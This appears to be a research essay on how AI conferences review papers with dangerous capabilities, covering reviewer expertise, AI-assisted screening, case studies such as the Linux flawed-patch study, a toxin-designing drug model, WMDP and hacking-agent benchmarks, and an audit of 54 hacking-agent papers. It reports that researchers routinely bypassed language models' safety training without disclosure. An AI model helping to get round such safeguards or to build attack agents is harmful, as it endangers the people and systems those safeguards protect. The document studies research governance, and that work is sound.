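NeurIPS published the expertise of its 105 ethics reviewers in 2021. The table shows this expertise alongside the number of papers flagged in each area. On average, reviewers had almost three areas of expertise.

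| Area | Ethics reviewers with this expertise | Flagged papers | Flagged papers per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 | 34 | 0.4 |
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | 47 | 52 | 1.1 |
| Responsible research practice | 45 | 30 | 0.7 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 43 | 22 | 0.5 |
| Privacy and security | 34 | 51 | 1.5 |
| Research integrity | 24 | 47 | 2.0 |
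| Legal compliance | 13 | 28 | 2.2 |

Almost nine in ten ethics reviewers knew about discrimination and bias, but only about a third knew about privacy and security. Reviewers flagged more papers for privacy and security than for discrimination and bias. A typical ethics reviewer read four or five papers, so in theory there were enough people to cover every area.

But the areas are too broad to show who could have judged a hacking agent. Some of the 34 people under "privacy and security" may have been experts on exploits, and others may have been lawyers or social scientists who study data protection. If ten of them were experts on exploits, and the conference had drawn two of the 34 at random for a paper on a hacking agent, the pair would have included such an expert only about half the time.

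The table's categories don't show which reviewers knew biology. A paper on a model that designs toxins would probably have gone to the 47 people under "inappropriate potential applications". One of them may have been a biochemist, but the assignment algorithm could not have picked that person out. NeurIPS's accounts of its 2022 and 2023 processes have no comparable breakdown of expertise.

Technical reviewers are experts in machine learning, but many have no training in ethics. Bengio and colleagues recommended more guidance and training on which papers to flag. A year later, reviewers at NeurIPS were still asking for examples of when to use the flag, and some did not know whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper.

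One complaint about ethics reviewers is that they may understand ethics but misjudge the technology. ACL's recommendations give an invented example of a bad review, in which the reviewer objects that a school system uses a model with only 60% accuracy. ACL comments that 60% may be the best anyone has achieved, and that the model may still be useful. A reviewer could make the same kind of mistake about a hacking agent that breaks into 60% of its test servers. That result would be alarming if the servers ran current software with ordinary settings, but much less so if the researchers had planted easy flaws in them.

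Reviewers need some knowledge of security to judge a hacking agent properly. They have to know what free hacking tools can already do and whether a reader could rebuild any withheld code from the paper in an afternoon. ACL tells ethics reviewers that they need not check equations or comment on the experimental design. This is reasonable when the concern is underpaid annotators, but the experimental design largely determines how dangerous a hacking agent is.

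Authors sometimes dismiss an ethical concern by pointing to the reviewer's background. In several of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read, the authors' replies treated the ethical criticism as a dispute over their discipline's conventions, or over what a reader needs to know to understand the paper. They may well have been right in some cases. Nishi and colleagues recommend matching reviewers to papers by field, partly because authors would find it harder to dismiss criticism from someone who knows the subject.

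Security experts would not settle every case either. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reports interviews with 24 people in that field, most of whom found ethics hard to define. Many described it as a balance of harms and benefits, and one thought it could be unethical to avoid a little harm if the research would do a lot of good. Researchers who publish attacks can judge whether an exploit works, but they are used to the argument that publication helps defenders and may be too quick to assume that someone will fix the flaw.

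A hazardous paper should have one reviewer from each side, which two ethics reviewers per paper would already allow. The 2021 NeurIPS algorithm matched reviewers to papers by expertise while minimizing the largest individual workload, but it could not distinguish a security engineer from a privacy lawyer.

ACL's recommendations are inconsistent on the more basic question of what ethics reviewers are for. One passage limits the ethics chairs' remit to ethical issues "in the execution of the research". In another, under the heading of dual use, reviewers should look for failures to consider harmful applications. A team that tests its hacking agent on its own machines has probably done nothing wrong in executing the research, so under the narrower remit even a fully qualified reviewer would have little to say about the paper.

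### Recruitment, matching and better flags

An open call helped NeurIPS roughly triple its pool of ethics reviewers in 2023, and 76 people volunteered for emergency reviews. Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), that year's ethics review chairs, put out another open call for anyone "able and willing" to take part. The 2026 call is similar.

Open calls for volunteers solved the shortage of ethics reviewers, but they are less suited to finding reviewers with particular expertise, because the volunteers are likely to be people already interested in AI ethics. Neither the 2024 call nor the 2026 call mentions a need for experts in computer security or biology. A conference that wanted a specialist, such as a virologist, would probably have to invite one directly.

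Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) recommend a separate ethics committee that is smaller and more multidisciplinary than the program committee. They wrote their report, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, for the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories. They also suggest recruiting a pool of experts whom authors could consult. They warn that authors, because they know their subject well, may notice ethical problems that an ethics committee does not raise. This is quite likely when the paper is about a hacking agent, but relying on authors to point out the worst danger in their own paper is a weak safeguard.

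ACL's advice on expertise is more practical. Its ethics chairs should ask for new reviewers if nobody in the pool can assess a paper, and they can pair newcomers with experienced reviewers. This works only if the chairs recognize that the expertise is missing during a short screening of many flagged papers.

Shortly before the 2022 conference, the NeurIPS ethics chairs reported complaints that the categories on the review form did not make it easy to match papers with reviewers. They suggested adding categories and changing some existing ones. The main addition in 2023 was a box for breaches of the Code of Ethics, which is useful for recording a missing safeguard but does not help find a reviewer with the right expertise. In 2024, NeurIPS gave ethics reviewers examples of safety and security concerns: autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes.

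The 2021 NeurIPS form required reviewers to say whether a paper needed ethics review, but describing the problem and naming the area of expertise were optional. The ethics chairs reported that in 2022 technical reviewers could not add reasons beyond the listed categories, so ethics reviewers sometimes had trouble working out what the issue was. In 2023, reviewers had to name at least one area, which eliminated blank flags, but 50 flags in the datasets track were still mistaken.

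A written reason would help more, but many of ACL Rolling Review's reviewers don't write one. ICML tells reviewers to explain their flags, but the explanation field is optional on its 2026 review form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces. The explanation matters more than usual for papers on hacking or biology, because the form has no box for either subject. With one sentence such as "the appendix has working exploits for unpatched routers", the organizers would know what kind of reviewer to look for.

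In February 2024, Alikhani and Prabhakaran tried to reduce mistaken ethics flags by listing the common ones. It is not clear that their advice had much effect. When ACL later copied their complaint about missing justifications into its general recommendations, the editors added the word "still", which suggests the problem had continued.

Alikhani and Prabhakaran tell reviewers that a problem they have already identified, such as a lack of informed consent, usually belongs in the ordinary review. This saves time if the reviewer is right about how serious the problem is, but it could also increase the number of papers that ethics review misses. For example, a language researcher who sees a new way around a chatbot's safety training may decide that a sentence about misuse is enough, and then nobody with a security background will see the paper before the acceptance decision.

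**Training.** The University of Washington's *Ethics Review Assignment* has students act as NeurIPS ethics reviewers. Each student picks one of five published machine learning papers, from which the teachers have removed all discussion of ethics, and reviews it as if it had never included any. A conference could use the same exercise to train reviewers, and could also measure how far they agree by having everyone review the same five papers, one of them on a hacking agent.

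### Screening by AI

A program that read every submission could catch papers that no reviewer flags. No large machine learning conference appears to have published a test of using AI to screen submissions for dangerous capabilities, but some have tried AI on related tasks.

The largest trial took place in late 2025 at AAAI-26, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The whole process took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews supplemented the human ones and contained no scores.

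A smaller model, o4-mini, then checked the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, and ethical concerns about the papers. The researchers inspected everything it marked. They mention only "a few papers flagged for ethical concerns", for reasons including possible breaches of software licenses and a dataset that might reveal people's identities. If the AI had flagged papers as often as human reviewers do at NeurIPS and ICLR, it would have flagged roughly 700 to 1,400.

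The low number is weak evidence about the papers. The smaller model read only the reviews, so it could detect a hazard only if GPT-5 had written about it. GPT-5 had separate instructions for assessing a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, but none for assessing harm. Its review of a hacking agent could discuss baselines and statistics at length without mentioning that the authors were about to release the agent. Even on ordinary scientific points, 49% of the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey thought the AI review had overlooked something a human would likely have caught.

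Other trials have been further from ethics review. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that checked papers against the NeurIPS checklist, using 234 papers whose authors had volunteered. NeurIPS later offered authors feedback from a Google tool that looks for problems of method, clarity and technical correctness. Reviewers and area chairs cannot see the feedback, so the tool could not have alerted them to a dangerous paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) came closer, because it included an ethics flag among the questions for AI reviewers. The possible answers were the usual NeurIPS areas, and the examples for "privacy and security" were consent, surveillance and data storage.

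An AI screener that looked only for possible harm would probably flag too many papers. Hashemi and colleagues showed that language models can invent a plausible misuse for ordinary language research. Narrower questions would be more useful, such as whether a paper comes with working exploit code, whether the authors tested it on systems they did not own, and whether they say they told the owners.

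ICLR's 2026 check for invented references is a reasonable model for a hazard screen's procedure. Software compared the references in each submission with bibliographic databases and a web search. It made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. ICLR therefore had area chairs check the flagged references and program chairs check them again, so that at least three people saw each paper. A hazard screen would need more specialized people to check its flags, because judging whether an exploit is worth worrying about takes a security researcher, while anyone can confirm that a cited paper does not exist.

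## Individual papers that tested the process

In the best-documented dispute over an attack paper, a leading security conference accepted the paper in 2020, and its authors withdrew it in April 2021 because of how they had treated the people they experimented on. Critics hardly discussed the danger of publishing the attack. When publication was the main concern, as with a set of test questions on weapons-related knowledge, the authors mostly decided for themselves what to withhold.

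### Harm from doing a study and harm from publishing it

Researchers can do harm while carrying out a study, for example by deceiving people, and that harm is just as bad if nobody publishes the results. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) lists among the ethical failures of language research an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, in which researchers hid from users that they were dealing with a language model.

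Other harm comes only from publication. A team that tests a hacking agent on its own machines hurts nobody. The risk begins when other people can read about the agent or run it. Sometimes the main danger is an artifact, such as the code, which authors can withhold while publishing the rest. If the knowledge itself is dangerous, publishing the paper gives it to every reader.

Conference review happens after the research is done, so rejecting a harmful study only denies the authors a reward and discourages others from doing similar work. Rejection can still prevent some of the harm from publishing, unless a preprint has already disclosed everything.

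People interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of ethics at security and privacy conferences, drew a similar distinction. Authors who haven't told a vendor about a flaw can often fix that during the rebuttal, but nobody can undo the mistreatment of participants. The interviewees generally saw rejection as a last resort, but one ethics committee chair would also reject a paper for missing disclosure if the call for papers had explicitly required it.

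### A model that predicted prison terms

In 2019, EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, published a paper by Huajie Chen and colleagues on predicting prison sentences. They trained a model on a large collection of Chinese court cases to predict the charges against a defendant and the prison term for each. The paper caused some debate, and Leins, Lau and Baldwin used it in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020) to ask who should decide what the field may publish.

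Leins and colleagues first objected to the data Chen's team had used. The court records were public, but the dataset omitted only first names, so a surname and a location might identify a defendant, especially one from an ethnic minority. Chen's paper did not mention any ethics approval. If a court later reopened a case and overturned the verdict, the dataset would still record the defendant as guilty. Chen's team had raised ethical concerns about how people might apply the model, but Leins and colleagues thought the team had missed the problems with the data.

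Leins and colleagues also considered dual use and decided that it was not the main issue. They were worried about the model's "primary use", helping courts sentence people. Safeguards against misuse would not address that objection, since the intended user is a judge. Leins and colleagues thought it arguable that algorithms should have no part in decisions about a person's freedom.

EMNLP's call for papers had rules on anonymity, duplicate submission, originality and the truth of the results, but gave reviewers no rule on harm. For 2020, the conference asked authors to discuss ethical issues and reserved the right to reject papers that handled them inadequately.

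Leins and colleagues doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics should act as an ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to do so. They preferred a structured description of every new dataset and perhaps a risk assessment for every release of code or a model, with a plan for managing any risks. The risk assessment is more useful for dangerous-capability papers because, as they noted about the text generator GPT-2, a description of the training data is unlikely to help when the worry is what people can do with the model.

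### Flawed patches for Linux

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota studied whether someone could sneak security flaws into open-source software by hiding them in small, apparently helpful patches. They sent flawed patches from anonymous email addresses to the developers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without telling them that this was research.

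According to the program committee's statement, the paper received four reviews at IEEE S&P 2021, all in favor, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed up. Because every reviewer had recommended acceptance, the committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting. The review form also had no ethics checkbox that might have drawn attention to the comment.

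In November 2020, the authors posted the abstract on Twitter, and several outsiders objected that the study had used human subjects. The program chairs asked the authors to consult their university's institutional review board. The board decided that the work was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The committee later called this a mistake, since researchers should get such a ruling before they start a study.

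In December 2020, Wu and Lu published *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, in which they apologized for a misleading abstract and said they wanted to make the patching process more secure. In an open letter, the security engineer Morten Linderud and the computer scientist Santiago Torres-Arias still asked the committee to reconsider. They had spoken to members of the kernel's core team, who seemed never to have heard of the experiment, and they feared that automated systems might have copied flawed patches into other releases without the later fixes.

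The committee's investigation found no such damage. The authors had sent five patches. Three were flawed, and the kernel developers accepted none of them. A fourth was valid and went into the kernel, and the fifth was unrelated and sent by accident. The experiment still took up developers' time without their consent and put widely used software at some risk.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, after an unrelated project by the same group renewed public discussion of the paper. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) announced on April 21 that the kernel community had banned the university from contributing and that the department had suspended the research. Kernel developers also rechecked the university's earlier contributions, which a report quoted by Machek (2021) on their mailing list called an "emergency re-review".

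Three days after the ban, the researchers apologized in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). They explained that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have watched for flawed patches. This is a difficulty in testing whether people notice an attack, but the committee concluded that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have produced evidence at least as good, with much less potential for harm.

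Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on April 26, saying they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have other researchers treat it as a model. Both reasons concern how they did the study, not what an attacker could learn from the paper.

By then the whole program committee was investigating, with more than 170 recorded interactions between members. The committee found that the authors had given the review board too little detail about the experiment, and that the study did not follow the principles of the *Menlo Report*. It also found that the paper described the patches misleadingly in places and that the experiments did not convincingly support its main claims. The four original reviewers had missed these problems too. The chairs were planning a vote on retraction when the withdrawal arrived, so the committee never had to decide.

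The committee's statement links to two documents in which the authors describe each patch. The committee is unlikely to have included these links if it had thought the knowledge itself was dangerous. Its reviewers had already noted that the basic idea of secretly adding flaws to open-source projects was not new.

For 2022, the conference added ethics checkboxes for authors and reviewers and set up a standing ethics committee that could reject papers whatever their technical merit. Approval by an institutional review board would not exempt a paper. The organizers modeled the process partly on ICLR's ethics review, so security and machine learning conferences have influenced each other. They wanted committee members with a background in "human-subjects research and related fields". That background is more useful for judging another case like the Linux one than for judging a paper whose main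 risk is that someone will use it.

### A drug-discovery model turned to toxic compounds

The Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, runs a conference series on new technologies and arms control. An invitation often prompts speakers to think about how someone could misuse their work, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. In 2021, a speaker from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described how his company had explored this by using its own model for designing medicines to look for poisons.

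*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that the model proposed tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours. They included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them, so the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not that the new molecules would work as weapons.

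Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the result as a comment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Ekins reproduces its summary in a set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which describes how a thought experiment had "evolved into a computational proof". The authors withheld operational detail and had first presented the work to specialists in chemical weapons and arms control, who were better able than most readers to do something about it.

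The journal also chose its reviewers sensibly. The two it thanked by name were Gisbert Schneider, who works on computer-aided drug design, and Carina Prunkl, who had studied the NeurIPS impact statements.

Von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (April 2022) disputed the warning, calling the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarking that the world already had enough of them. This is a reasonable point about the new molecules, because a would-be poisoner can choose from agents that are known to work. It has less force against the advice that drug companies guard their models more carefully. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the original paper a "wake-up call" for those companies.

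The case also suggests that a study done entirely on a computer can create risks before anyone publishes it. After those six hours, the company had a file of possible weapons that an intruder could steal. NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics*, which has this article on its reading list, includes a section on harms caused by the research process. That section covers the treatment of participants and the handling of data about people but does not mention experiments that create dangerous information, so a reviewer would have to raise that concern under another heading.

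### A test of weapons-related knowledge

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions to measure how much a language model knows that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Writing the questions cost more than $200,000. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, published at ICML in 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues also used the benchmark to test "unlearning", or removing such knowledge from a trained model.

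The questions and answers in a public test of dangerous knowledge could themselves teach something dangerous. Li and colleagues therefore avoided the most sensitive facts and asked about related ones, such as background that a weapon-maker would need to know first. They argued that a model that does badly on these questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

They then screened the questions in several steps:

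1. Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team immediately excluded it.
2. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, because most of the concerns were in those subjects.
3. Outside lawyers helped the team check that publication would comply with US export controls.

In 2020, Leins and colleagues compared AI with the work of Ron Fouchier, a virologist whom the Dutch government required to get an export license before publishing research on bird flu. They wrote that export controls did not govern algorithms. Four years later, the WMDP team added an export check, evidently because it thought the law might restrict a list of questions for testing AI models.

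The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test set. Two language models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is evidence that the public questions can stand in for the private ones, so researchers could measure the hazard reasonably well without publishing the most sensitive material, at least for this kind of factual knowledge.

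The screening could not remove every objection. Li and colleagues acknowledged that unlearning may deprive defenders of useful knowledge, particularly in computer security, and that a low score could create a false sense of safety. Multiple-choice questions also cannot show whether a model would actually help someone carry out an attack.

*The WMDP Benchmark* had 4,157 questions in its first public version, from March 2024, and 3,668 as published at ICML. According to the project's own notes, copied on ecosyste.ms, the team corrected formatting errors in April 2024 and also dropped some cybersecurity questions that month for being too long. These changes may not account for the whole difference of 489, but they make it poor evidence that ethics review led to the removal of questions.

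That year, ICML told its reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm. The published paper would probably be much the same whether or not anyone flagged it, because the authors had done most of the relevant work before submitting it.

### Hacking benchmarks from 2024 to 2026

Several teams have since published tests of how well AI agents can hack, and the reasons they give in their ethics statements for releasing such work have changed. *Cybench* (2024), one of the earlier tests, released all its code and the full details of its test runs. Its developers justified this by saying that their tests had not revealed significant risks and that they believed publication would do more for security than for attackers.

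The first reason depended on what models could do at the time. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous skill. In each of its 898 real cases, an agent receives an input that triggers a bug in a program and has to turn it into a working attack. *ExploitGym* acknowledges in its ethics statement that such agents could make attacks possible for less skilled people. The paper also reports that the best agents got past widely used defenses in a "non-trivial fraction of cases", so it could not claim that testing revealed no significant risk.

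They instead defend the benchmark by pointing out that security researchers have long written exploits to find out how serious a flaw is and whether a defense works, and that the benchmark's tests ran in isolated software environments. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its 2026 conference. Thorsten Holz, one of the authors, was a program chair of the security conference that had to deal with the Linux paper.

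*MobileCybench* (2026) is more explicit about what to publish and what to withhold. It tests whether agents can find and exploit flaws in open-source mobile apps. The researchers ran the apps and servers on their own isolated systems, so the tests put no real users at risk. But they found 23 previously unknown flaws in software that other people were using. They reported all of them to the developers, and six had received public identification numbers by the time of the paper.

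The team released the test software, 13 app environments and 495 automated checks. It withheld the agents' exploits and logs, which could have given attackers working tools, but readers can still learn how capable the agents are. Of the flaws it found itself, the team released test cases for five that were already public, and it plans to add others as developers release fixes.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, ICLR 2026) is a benchmark built from 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. According to a summary by Papernotes, it includes only flaws that had been patched at least three months earlier. This protects only people who install updates.

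The *MobileCybench* team says it weighed the dual-use question as earlier benchmarks had and, like them, chose to release. The precedent is weakened because *Cybench* was released partly on the grounds that the risk was low, and later agents have exceeded that level of risk. The newer release is supported mainly by the team's decision to withhold the exploits, which the *Cybench* team had not done with its own runs.

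Authors usually write ethics statements before review, so the statements are evidence of the authors' judgment. They cannot show whether a reviewer flagged the paper or asked for a change.

### What the objections were about

| Case | Main concern | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison-term model | Intended use and defendants' privacy | Published; the conference added an ethics rule for 2020 | No one had a rule to apply |
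| Linux patches | Conduct of the study | Accepted, then withdrawn | The authors, under public pressure |
| Toxic compounds | Knowledge that a drug model can be redirected, and the list of molecules | Published without operational detail | The authors |
| WMDP | The artifact: questions and answers | Published without 122 sensitive questions | The authors, with experts and lawyers |
| *MobileCybench* | The artifact: working exploits | Made public without exploits or unfixed flaws | The authors |

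The Linux paper is the only one of the five that a conference came close to removing, because of how the research was conducted. In the last three cases, the authors published the main result and withheld a more dangerous part, which was possible because the two could be separated. The separation was only partial for the drug-discovery model, since knowing that the idea works gives some help to anyone who wants to try it.

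Conduct is also easier for a committee to judge than potential misuse. The Linux investigators could compare patches, emails and forms with established principles on consent. A committee considering the WMDP questions would have had to predict who might use them and what those people already knew. Judging a flagged dangerous-capability paper usually requires that kind of prediction, so the Linux case is a poor guide to how a committee would decide.

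### Why the known cases are unrepresentative

The public mostly hears about ethics review when it fails. If a reviewer persuades a team to remove an exploit before publication, there is often no public record of it. For example, NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight main-track papers in 2021 but did not name them in its retrospective. Readers who know only the famous disputes could conclude that the process never works, because they can't see the cases where it may have succeeded.

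Cases with identifiable victims are also more likely to become public. The Linux developers knew what had happened to them, had standing to complain, and could ban a university. People harmed by a published hacking tool will rarely know whether the attacker read a paper, or which one. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent harm from doing a study relative to harm from publishing it.

Cautious authors are also overrepresented, because they leave more for others to discuss. Urbina's team wanted attention for its warning, and the WMDP team described its screening at length. Researchers who publish a dangerous tool with a single sentence about misuse leave much less to discuss, and teams that decide not to publish leave nothing.

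The conferences' rules on openness add to the distortion. NeurIPS and ICML need the authors' permission to make a rejected paper public, and authors have little reason to give it if their paper was rejected as too dangerous.

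## What authors of hazardous papers report

Well-known cases reveal little about how most authors handle a hazard, so several research teams have read many published papers and recorded what the authors wrote. In the audit closest to dangerous-capability research, 31 of 54 papers on hacking agents mentioned possible misuse, but only 8 reported a concrete countermeasure. Such audits are good evidence of what authors published, weaker evidence of what they did, and even weaker evidence of whether a conference's rules made them do it.

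### NeurIPS impact statements in 2020 and 2021

The broader impact statements required in 2020 gave researchers their first large sample. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of them in random order and grouped passages by theme until new statements added no new themes. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias in 24% and robustness in 21%. None of the eleven kinds of impact they tabulated was about hacking or weapons. Some authors did warn that malicious people could misuse their work, sometimes in a brief caveat near the end. About a fifth of the statements recommended ways to use AI safely and effectively, and only 72 of the 300 indicated who should act.

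In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues used software to collect and measure all 1,898 statements from that year, which averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers, and 25% of theoretical ones, effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". Words for benefits were more common than words for harms. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, then a powerful new language model. Length is only a rough measure of thought, though, and does not show whether the authors took any precautions.

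The impact statement was optional in 2021. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), found that only 768 accepted papers (33%) included one. In a random sample of 231 of these papers, 33 mentioned malicious users, 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce harm, and 5 (2.2%) reported having put one into practice. In the example they quote, researchers had reduced the energy needed to train a type of model, which does nothing to prevent misuse. Most of the papers probably needed no safeguard against misuse, so the low figures do not show that researchers doing dangerous work were careless.

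Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. The sample covers every flagged paper that NeurIPS accepted but leaves out 215 rejected ones, whose reviews are not public. In 49 reviews, ethics reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they asked them to do something toward reducing the harm. They asked for additions to the paper in 64 reviews and for removals in only 6, including the removal of an example attack. Another reviewer, of a paper on a privacy attack, thought the authors should ideally have had a defense ready but would accept a fuller discussion of possible protections.

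Ethics reviewers therefore mostly asked for more text. Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were generally open to at least some of the suggestions. In one exchange, about a method that could help people copy someone else's model, the authors agreed that the danger was real and promised to discuss it in the final version. (Whether authors kept such promises is a separate question.)

### Fifty-four hacking agents

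For their audit, Happe and Cito looked for papers whose main contribution was an agent in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks. A database search in June 2026 produced 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. Because the database lacks many preprints, they also checked 186 papers that cite either of two early works on hacking agents, and added 19 more. The final 54 papers date from 2023 to 2026.

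Happe and Cito scored every paper on eleven dimensions, most of which they derived from both the *Menlo Report* and the 2026 rules of six security conferences. The table gives the number of papers with each score.

| Dimension | Explicit | Partial | Absent | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | 20 | 17 | 17 | – |
| Stakeholders and benefits | 30 | 24 | 0 | – |
| Harms weighed against benefits | 4 | 20 | 30 | – |
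| Dual use recognized | 19 | 12 | 23 | – |
| Effect of better future models | 2 | 7 | 45 | – |
| Protection of the experiment | 18 | 31 | 5 | – |
| Review by an ethics board | 0 | 1 | 9 | 44 |
| Disclosure of new vulnerabilities | 1 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Disclosure of bypassed AI safeguards | 0 | 3 | 9 | 42 |
| Release conditions | 4 | 6 | 21 | 23 |
| Advice for defenders | 4 | 13 | 37 | – |

In the scores for release conditions, "explicit" means that the authors withheld their code or restricted access to it for security reasons. "Partial" means that they printed the agent's attack prompts but did not release the full code, and "absent" means that they released the code openly. The 23 papers under "not applicable" did not mention whether the code was available.

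In 49 papers (91%), authors described at least one precaution in their experiments, such as running the agent on an isolated virtual machine or having a person approve its commands. These precautions keep an agent from attacking the wrong computer during a test, but they do little to stop a criminal who downloads the agent later. Twenty-one teams (39%) had released their code.

In every paper, the authors named at least one group that would benefit from the work. In 39 papers they cited the shortage of human security testers or the wish to make testing available to more people, and in 8 they cited preparing defenders. Wider access also benefits attackers, but the authors listed them among the people affected in only 17 papers.

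Only two papers acknowledged that better language models would make the agent easier to abuse. This omission from the other papers is serious because newer models have already made existing hacking tools much better.

In nine papers, researchers deliberately got around a language model's safety training, and none of them reported telling the company that made the model. In three others, researchers picked a model with weaker safeguards. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to treat bypassing safety training as a routine byproduct of their work. Three teams that reported no bypass did contact AI companies about dangerous abilities they had observed.

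### How large the gap is

Happe and Cito count three things as concrete countermeasures: telling the responsible company about a vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard, restricting the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers, such as setting up a "tarpit", a decoy that traps an automated attacker. They do not count general advice to secure one's systems.

Eight papers met this standard. In four, the authors restricted their code. In the other four, they gave specific advice, and one of those teams also found and reported a new vulnerability. The 4:1 gap is the ratio of the 31 papers that recognized dual use to these 8.

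That comparison counts a paper as recognizing the risk if it mentions dual use even in passing, but doesn't count general advice to defenders as a countermeasure. The table shows how much the ratio depends on these counting rules. Happe and Cito calculated the 4:1, 2:1 and 1.4:1 ratios, and the others follow from their counts.

| Recognition | Papers | Countermeasure | Papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
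| Any mention of dual use | 31 | Restricted code or reported a vulnerability | 5 | 6:1 |
| Any mention of dual use | 31 | The same, or advice specific to AI attackers | 8 | 4:1 |
| Concrete example of misuse or its impact | 19 | The same, or advice specific to AI attackers | 8 | 2.4:1 |
| Any mention of dual use | 31 | Any of these, or general advice | 18 | About 2:1 |
| Any mention, or protection of the experiment | 52 | Any of these, or no sign of released code | 38 | 1.4:1 |
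| Any mention of dual use | 31 | Any of these, or no sign of released code | 38 | 0.8:1 |

(In one place, Happe and Cito give 17 papers for the fourth row, but their percentages and subtotals fit 18.)

The ratio is about 2:1 if both counts are strict or both are lenient, which seems the fairest summary of what the authors wrote. General advice also deserves some credit, because most of these agents automate known attacks, and installing patches is a good defense against those. But even specific advice is only text. Only five of the 54 papers reported what Happe and Cito count as a countermeasure outside the text, and by that standard the gap is wider than in their headline figure.

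Happe and Cito call the 1.4:1 ratio the most charitable reading. It assumes that authors who did not mention their code withheld it to prevent abuse, and that anyone who protected an experiment had implicitly recognized dual use. The first assumption is generous to authors, since they may have kept the code for commercial reasons or never got around to publishing it. But the second makes them look worse, because it raises the number who saw a danger from 31 to 52. Without it, more authors took countermeasures than recognized a danger, though only because those who did not mention their code are still counted as withholding it to prevent abuse.

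Authors who recognized dual use may also have been more likely to act on it. Seven of the 31 papers that mentioned it reported a concrete countermeasure (23%), compared with one of the other 23 (4%). This fivefold difference is uncertain because the sample is small. Happe and Cito conclude that the difference disappears for concrete countermeasures because their test gives a p-value of 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that result does not show that there is no difference. If general advice also counts, the figures are 52% and 9%, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

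### Limits of the audit

Happe coded all 54 papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then coded the papers using the same instructions, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements. This would catch many slips, but not a misjudgment that Happe and both models shared. No second person coded the whole set independently.

Five of the papers are the auditors' own work, including at least two of the four that received the top score for weighing harms against benefits. This may only mean that people who study ethics write better ethics sections. Happe and Cito also criticized their own work, marking their 2023 paper, one of the earliest in the field, as having bypassed a model's safeguards without disclosure.

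Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks, evaluations of what models can do, and programs that only generate exploits, so their sample has nothing like *ExploitGym*, *CyberGym* or *MobileCybench*. Nobody has done the same count for benchmarks, so the 15% figure could be too low or too high for hazardous papers at machine learning conferences.

None of the 35 papers from the database search appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Only two appeared at any of the six security conferences whose rules Happe and Cito used, one at USENIX Security in 2024 and one at AsiaCCS in 2025. Most of the others came out in journals or at less prominent conferences. Happe and Cito found that most of the 54 papers would have failed the 2026 rules, but few of the authors were writing for conferences that now have such rules.

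Peer review had no visible benefit within the sample. Ethics discussions were about one and a half times as common in the 19 preprints as in the 35 database papers. All four restricted releases and the one reported vulnerability were also in preprints. Preprint authors were less cautious about releasing code or prompts, which 68% of them did, compared with 40% of the other authors. None of these differences is statistically significant, and some of the preprints may since have passed peer review.

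### Attacks on language models

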